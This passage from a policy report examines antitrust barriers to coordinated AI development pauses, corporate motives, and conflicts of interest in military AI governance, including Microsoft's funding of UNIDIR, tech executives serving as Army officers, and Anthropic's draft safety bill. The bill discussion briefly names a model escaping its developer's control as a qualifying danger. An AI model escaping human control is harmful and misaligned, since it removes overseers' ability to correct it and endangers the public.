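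A company that pauses by itself runs little legal risk because it makes no agreement, while a formal pact among rivals carries the most. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor would be easier to defend. But the commitments, mutual checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Responsible Care faced a similar problem, because competition law limits the penalties that a trade association can impose on its members.

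Fear of antitrust lawsuits already limits cooperation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. It quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs), though they had discussed how to identify it. Similar worries may have affected safety tests. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models they had already released.

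The law has also become less clear. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of its term. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on new ones.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued the companies within a week. They argued that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation.

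Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, were less hostile. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

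Guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the one in September. In 2014 the agencies said that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress still had to pass a law the next year to reassure them. A bill introduced in July 2026 would similarly protect companies that cooperate against dangers from AI, such as help with biological weapons. It would cover joint delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first. They would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

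Felstead thinks a binding law would be the cleanest solution but is unlikely for now. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, complying would not be a conspiracy. In the example, such a law would also keep customers from leaving for a less careful rival.

Companies can also use competition law as an excuse not to cooperate. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese companies that copied their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The cooperation was limited, but it suggests that rivals can work together when their own sales are at risk.

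### Can anyone tell concern from calculation?

A company's conduct rarely reveals its motive, because concern about harm and commercial interest often lead to the same decision. The supplier that values restraint at 5 may fear a pandemic or bad publicity. Support for a law also reveals little, since a careful firm would earn more under one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's later proposals for legislation, which include outside evaluators inside AI companies and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. An executive might propose these rules out of fear of the technology or to slow competitors down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) favors a commercial explanation.

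People within a company also want different things. In July 2026, Huamani reports, senior employees of several AI developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They may have been sincere even if their employers' investors wanted to go faster.

Restraint that outsiders were never likely to hear about, such as a refused order that comes to light years later in court records, would reveal more about a company's motives than a public promise. A firm concerned only with its image would have little reason to refuse. Acting when its own staff discover a danger also suggests more concern than waiting for a newspaper to report it. Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit only after press reports, though it may not have known earlier.

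A company's conduct after it has received credit for joining also helps show why it joined. If firms had joined Responsible Care mainly out of concern about pollution, members should have cleaned up faster than other firms. They did not, which suggests that image and protection were stronger motives, at least for the average member.

A company would show concern most convincingly by keeping a limit after the cost had clearly exceeded any commercial benefit. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 comes closest, because it put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. But the refusal was very public, and nobody knows how much the publicity was worth to the company. That same month, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development, citing competition.

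## What conflicts of interest arise, and how can they be contained?

Companies that help with arms control often have a conflict of interest, because the rules affect what they can sell. Microsoft helps fund the UN institute that is drafting a code for suppliers of military AI, and executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI have advised the US Army as officers. Safeguards can reduce such conflicts, but eliminating the conflicts usually means losing the companies' knowledge too.

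### Conflict, bias and capture

A person can have a conflict of interest without acting badly. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if the judge would have been fair, because outsiders can rarely tell what influenced a decision and people may favor their own interests without noticing. Proving bias is much harder than showing a conflict of interest, since a critic has to show that the person would have decided differently without the interest.

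Regulatory capture occurs when rules or rule-makers come to serve the interests of the firms they govern. Both weak and strict rules can suit an established firm. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Compulsory DNA screening, for example, might keep out small suppliers and still protect the public. To show capture, one therefore needs evidence that a company benefits from a rule, that it brought the rule about, and that the public is worse off.

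### Microsoft's money at UNIDIR

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, relies almost entirely on voluntary contributions. It received $786,442 from the UN's regular budget in 2025, which paid for little more than its director and executive officer. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists each donor and sum for 2025, as the previous report (UNIDIR, 2025) does for 2024. Microsoft was the only technology company among the 2025 donors. Its $250,000 was about 2.3 percent of voluntary contributions, but four of the five permanent members of the Security Council each gave less.

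| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $1,380,473 | $2,026,287 |
| Germany | $3,422,722 | $1,966,585 |
| United Kingdom | $873,347 | $388,085 |
| Microsoft | $215,000 | $250,000 |
| France | $311,267 | $201,266 |
| United States | $1,795,858 | $149,589 |
| Russia | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| All voluntary contributions | $12,700,812 | $11,067,086 |

Microsoft moved up the list mainly because governments cut back. Under its conservative plan for 2027, UNIDIR would spend $4.2 million more than it takes in. An institute in that position has some reason to avoid upsetting any donor, whether a company or a government.

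UNIDIR's accounts show less about donors' control over its work. In 2025 donors earmarked 44 percent of their money tightly for particular work and 49 percent loosely for programs, leaving 7 percent for UNIDIR to use as it chose. The donor table does not give this breakdown for Microsoft's contribution, so readers cannot tell whether it paid for work on military AI. Microsoft also helped launch UNIDIR's roundtable on AI and security and co-hosted a session with the institute at the 2024 REAIM summit. UNIDIR calls the roundtable "neutral, trusted and independent", but its public description leaves out who chooses the members and sets the agenda.

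Ganeeva (2026), in *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance*, argues that Microsoft uses such partnerships to build lasting influence over the rules. The company has said it prefers flexible principles, agreed among small groups of like-minded states, to formal treaties. The roundtable and the planned code for suppliers both produce voluntary guidance, which fits that preference. But UNIDIR had another reason to work on voluntary measures, since governments had failed to agree on binding ones. Ganeeva also concludes from Microsoft's dealings with Israel that the company has limited influence when a state's security is at stake.

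UNIDIR says that taking part in the roundtable implies no particular position. At least one of its researchers has publicly favored regulating the industry. Afina (2023) called concrete regulation of private firms in military AI necessary in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, published six months before the roundtable began. Afina later joined the roundtable, but an article written before it cannot show whether the partnership changed anything afterward.

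### Executives who advise their customers

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with large investments in AI, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. Executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon also sat on the commission. Winters (2022) reports in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military and won government contracts. The commission called for large increases in federal spending on AI and later boasted that its work had inspired hundreds of bills.

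Schmidt filed a 38-page financial disclosure, but the government withheld all of it from the public. The commission also resisted requests for its records until the privacy group EPIC, where Winters works, sued. A judge ordered the commission to open its meetings and records.

In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the commissioners' diversity as a strength, noting that the group included technologists, business executives and academics. Robert Work, the vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense. People could also support more spending on AI without owning any shares, as many who worried about China did.

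Schmidt clearly had conflicts of interest, but it is much less clear in which direction they would have influenced his advice. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that his private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019, which the group cites as one of his links to Chinese AI. That year he was publicly warning about China's use of the technology. Winters makes a better-supported criticism of the commission's priorities, that it offered few specific proposals to protect individuals from AI.

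On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined their unit, Detachment 201, in June 2026. Members advise senior officers for at least 112 hours a year.

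Some of these executives have far more at stake in their companies than in their Army pay of about $10,000 a year. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* says Sankar reportedly holds more than $200 million in stock and options, and that Palantir won an $823 million Army contract. OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract within days of the ceremony.

*Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com article, draws on interviews with nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. Those interviewed strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army did it. An Army spokesman said the executives would not make purchasing decisions. On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk.

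An Army spokesman has since given a fuller answer in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), saying that the officers must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. They also file confidential financial disclosures, and lawyers review each task. The law bars them from choosing vendors. The spokesman cited existing ethics regulations, so some of these duties may have applied from the start.

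These rules keep the officers away from the choice of supplier, but a company can also benefit when the Army decides what kind of product it needs. According to the Army, the first four officers influenced its work on autonomous systems, counter-drone technology and industrial investment. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar could not deal with any AI program as a reservist and had helped with managing talent instead. Applying that limit to every member would address much of this risk. Outsiders can't check whether the Army does so, because the disclosures are confidential and it has published few details of the officers' work.

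### The trade groups' letter on a European treaty

Companies also try to influence rules from outside government. In January 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, was finishing a treaty on AI. The software association SIIA (2024) and two other trade groups wrote to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, asking that the treaty not bind private companies. They argued that American lawmakers should decide the question and that European regulators had singled out American firms. They added that binding rules might conflict with the voluntary commitments leading AI companies had already made at the White House.

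Voluntary commitments can work against stronger rules, as in the last argument. Nobody could enforce those promises, but the trade groups could still cite them as a reason to avoid a binding treaty.

Campaigners and academics made the opposite request on the same day. CAIDP's *Open Letter to CoE AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) asked the European Union to insist that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally. The final treaty, adopted in May 2024, was closer to what the trade groups wanted. It mainly covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Governments must also address risks from other private firms, but can choose their own measures. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted the unequal treatment, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

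The three trade groups' letter to Blinken did not create the American position, however. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) had reported seven months earlier that the United States, backed by Britain, Canada and Israel, was trying to limit the treaty to public bodies. Companies may still have influenced officials privately before then, or the letter may have helped keep the government from compromising. The treaty would have done little for arms control in any case, because it excludes national defense.

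### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, although Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make them.

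Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the companies and their models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger. The companies could pay these evaluators, but the fee could not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

Anthropic's draft AI bill angered many people who had regarded the company as an ally. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that the company's business interests had won out over its concern for safety.

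Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that lawmakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it, partly because a first draft can set the terms for later bargaining. The company agreed to change part of the text, saying the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

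The high threshold for blocking a model would benefit a company that sells models. But the draft would also require outside evaluations, and Anthropic has supported other rules that bind it, including SB 53, a California safety law. In February 2026 it also pledged $20 million to a group backing candidates who favor AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that a rival group planned to spend $125 million supporting candidates who want lighter regulation.

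AI companies do not always lobby together. Munis (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois on what should happen when AI causes a disaster. Lawmakers can learn from such disputes because each company has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's proposal, but only if critics can see the proposals. Anthropic circulated its draft privately, so its critics could not respond to the details until someone leaked it.

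### When companies know more than officials

Officials often need the companies they regulate to explain the technology. Government testers examine unreleased AI models only with the developer's consent. A company can therefore influence a rule without lying, by choosing which risks to explain and which tests to make easy to run.

EPIC obtained presentations that outside groups had given to the AI commission. One described American AI policy as direct competition with China and argued that the United States was adopting AI too slowly. The commission's final report also stressed competition with China, but the presentation may not have changed anyone's mind, because Schmidt had already been making the same argument. Winters wants Congress to pay for more expertise inside government so that officials depend less on advisers with conflicts of interest.

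Governments have reason to listen to companies because officials who know too little may regulate badly. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a government that was apparently caught by surprise and improvised a heavy-handed response to an AI company. Officials used powers not designed for advanced AI and gave the company no due process. More contact with developers might have given officials time to prepare.

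Outside experts can supply some of this knowledge. Anthropic now gives a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR can form its own view of the company's systems, although Anthropic still decides whether to grant the team access.

### The government as regulator and customer

Governments also have a conflict of interest, because the departments that set limits on military technology also buy it. Afina notes that states remain the main customers for military AI. The Pentagon writes American policy on autonomous weapons, and a strict policy could keep it from buying a system it wants. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits than the company did.

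Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company did not get to make the rules: "Congress makes the rules, the president signed them, we execute them." That is a reasonable account of how laws work, but Congress has not passed a law that settles how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

Other departments have milder versions of the same problem. The Commerce Department promotes American business, but it would also register AI evaluators under Anthropic's draft and write the rules for DNA suppliers under the Senate bill.

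Congress faced a similar conflict in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could also give the power to limit military AI to an agency that does not buy it, though that agency would need access to classified work.

### What disclosure, funding rules and testing can do

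Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it does not remove a conflict. In June 2026 Michael Obadal, an Army under secretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of stock in SpaceX, a major Pentagon contractor. Levinthal (2026) found the purchase in a public filing and reported it in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*. The Army denied that the purchase created a conflict, and SpaceX has no contracts with the Army. The filing allowed a journalist to question the purchase, but it did not require Obadal to sell the stock.

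Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing did not correct for it enough. A government that publishes its advisers' investments still has to decide how much to discount their advice.

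Pooled funding separates a company from the people it pays, because several donors contribute to a common fund and someone else decides how to spend it. Money without conditions, which UNIDIR has appealed for, provides part of this separation by letting the institute choose its own projects. A large donor can still stop giving the next year.

The best evidence for this approach comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much of the effect came from central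 payment alone.

Anthropic's draft bill has a weaker rule, under which an evaluator's fee could not depend on the result of an assessment. An evaluator who hoped to work for the same company again might still be lenient. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would address this more directly.

Independent testing reduces the need to rely on a company's claims about its product. Government testers, for example, found faults in OpenAI's safeguards. But tests can only settle questions of fact, so someone still has to decide whether a danger justifies blocking a model's release.

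Letting companies advise but not decide is meant to limit conflicts of interest. The Army tries to do this by barring company executives who serve as its officers from choosing vendors, and the UN's cyber forum consults companies but leaves negotiation to governments. There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. They probably work better when the advice is public, because other experts can then challenge it before anyone acts on it.

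### When should companies be kept out?

The strictest model comes from public health. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, adopted in 2003, requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Guidelines agreed in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary for regulation and to make those meetings transparent. They also advise governments to reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with tobacco companies. The effect of this rule is hard to isolate because the same treaty also calls for higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places.

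The WHO has since adopted broader rules for dealing with companies, foundations and other outside groups. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), explains that developing countries led the campaign for these rules. By 2012 the Gates Foundation had become the organization's second-largest contributor, and it earmarked nearly all its contributions for projects it chose. The rules forbid the WHO to work with tobacco companies or the arms industry.

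Arms control bodies could not easily copy that ban. Tobacco companies sell a product that health officials want people to stop using, and officials can raise a cigarette tax without a manufacturer's help. Most of the chemicals, DNA and AI models discussed in arms control have legitimate uses, and regulators need to know how people make and use them. Without chemical companies' help, negotiators would have found it harder to design inspections that protected trade secrets.

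Daugirdas argues that governments remain in charge even when they let companies in. The share of international organizations that gave private groups some form of access rose from 56 percent in 1990 to more than 90 percent two decades later. But governments can withdraw access or impose new controls. After more than a hundred countries had adopted a private body's accounting standards, governments created a board to monitor that body.

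This argument is convincing about who may attend a meeting but less convincing about knowledge, because a government can dismiss a company's adviser in a day but may need years to train a replacement. Daugirdas also acknowledges that showing private groups are present is easier than measuring their effect.

Governments may also exclude companies for their own purposes. Daugirdas cites research finding that international organizations with more democratic members tend to be more open, while authoritarian governments often see outside groups as a threat. A rule that excludes a company for a stated conflict of interest, and gives it a chance to reply, would be harder to misuse than the unexplained vetoes in the UN cyber talks.

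A treaty can serve companies' interests even when they are excluded from drafting it. Euractiv reported that during the Council of Europe negotiations, governments held drafting meetings without companies or campaigners, partly to hide their own positions. The treaty still gave private firms much of the freedom that the trade groups wanted, because powerful governments wanted it too.

Excluding a company makes most sense when it has a record of abuse and officials can get the same knowledge elsewhere. The Pall Mall Process already declines to consult spyware vendors under sanctions, and officials can learn about their tools from security researchers and victims. An AI developer's knowledge of its own unreleased model would be harder to replace. Officials could instead require the developer to give evidence, have someone else test its claims, and make their decision without its representatives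 in the room.
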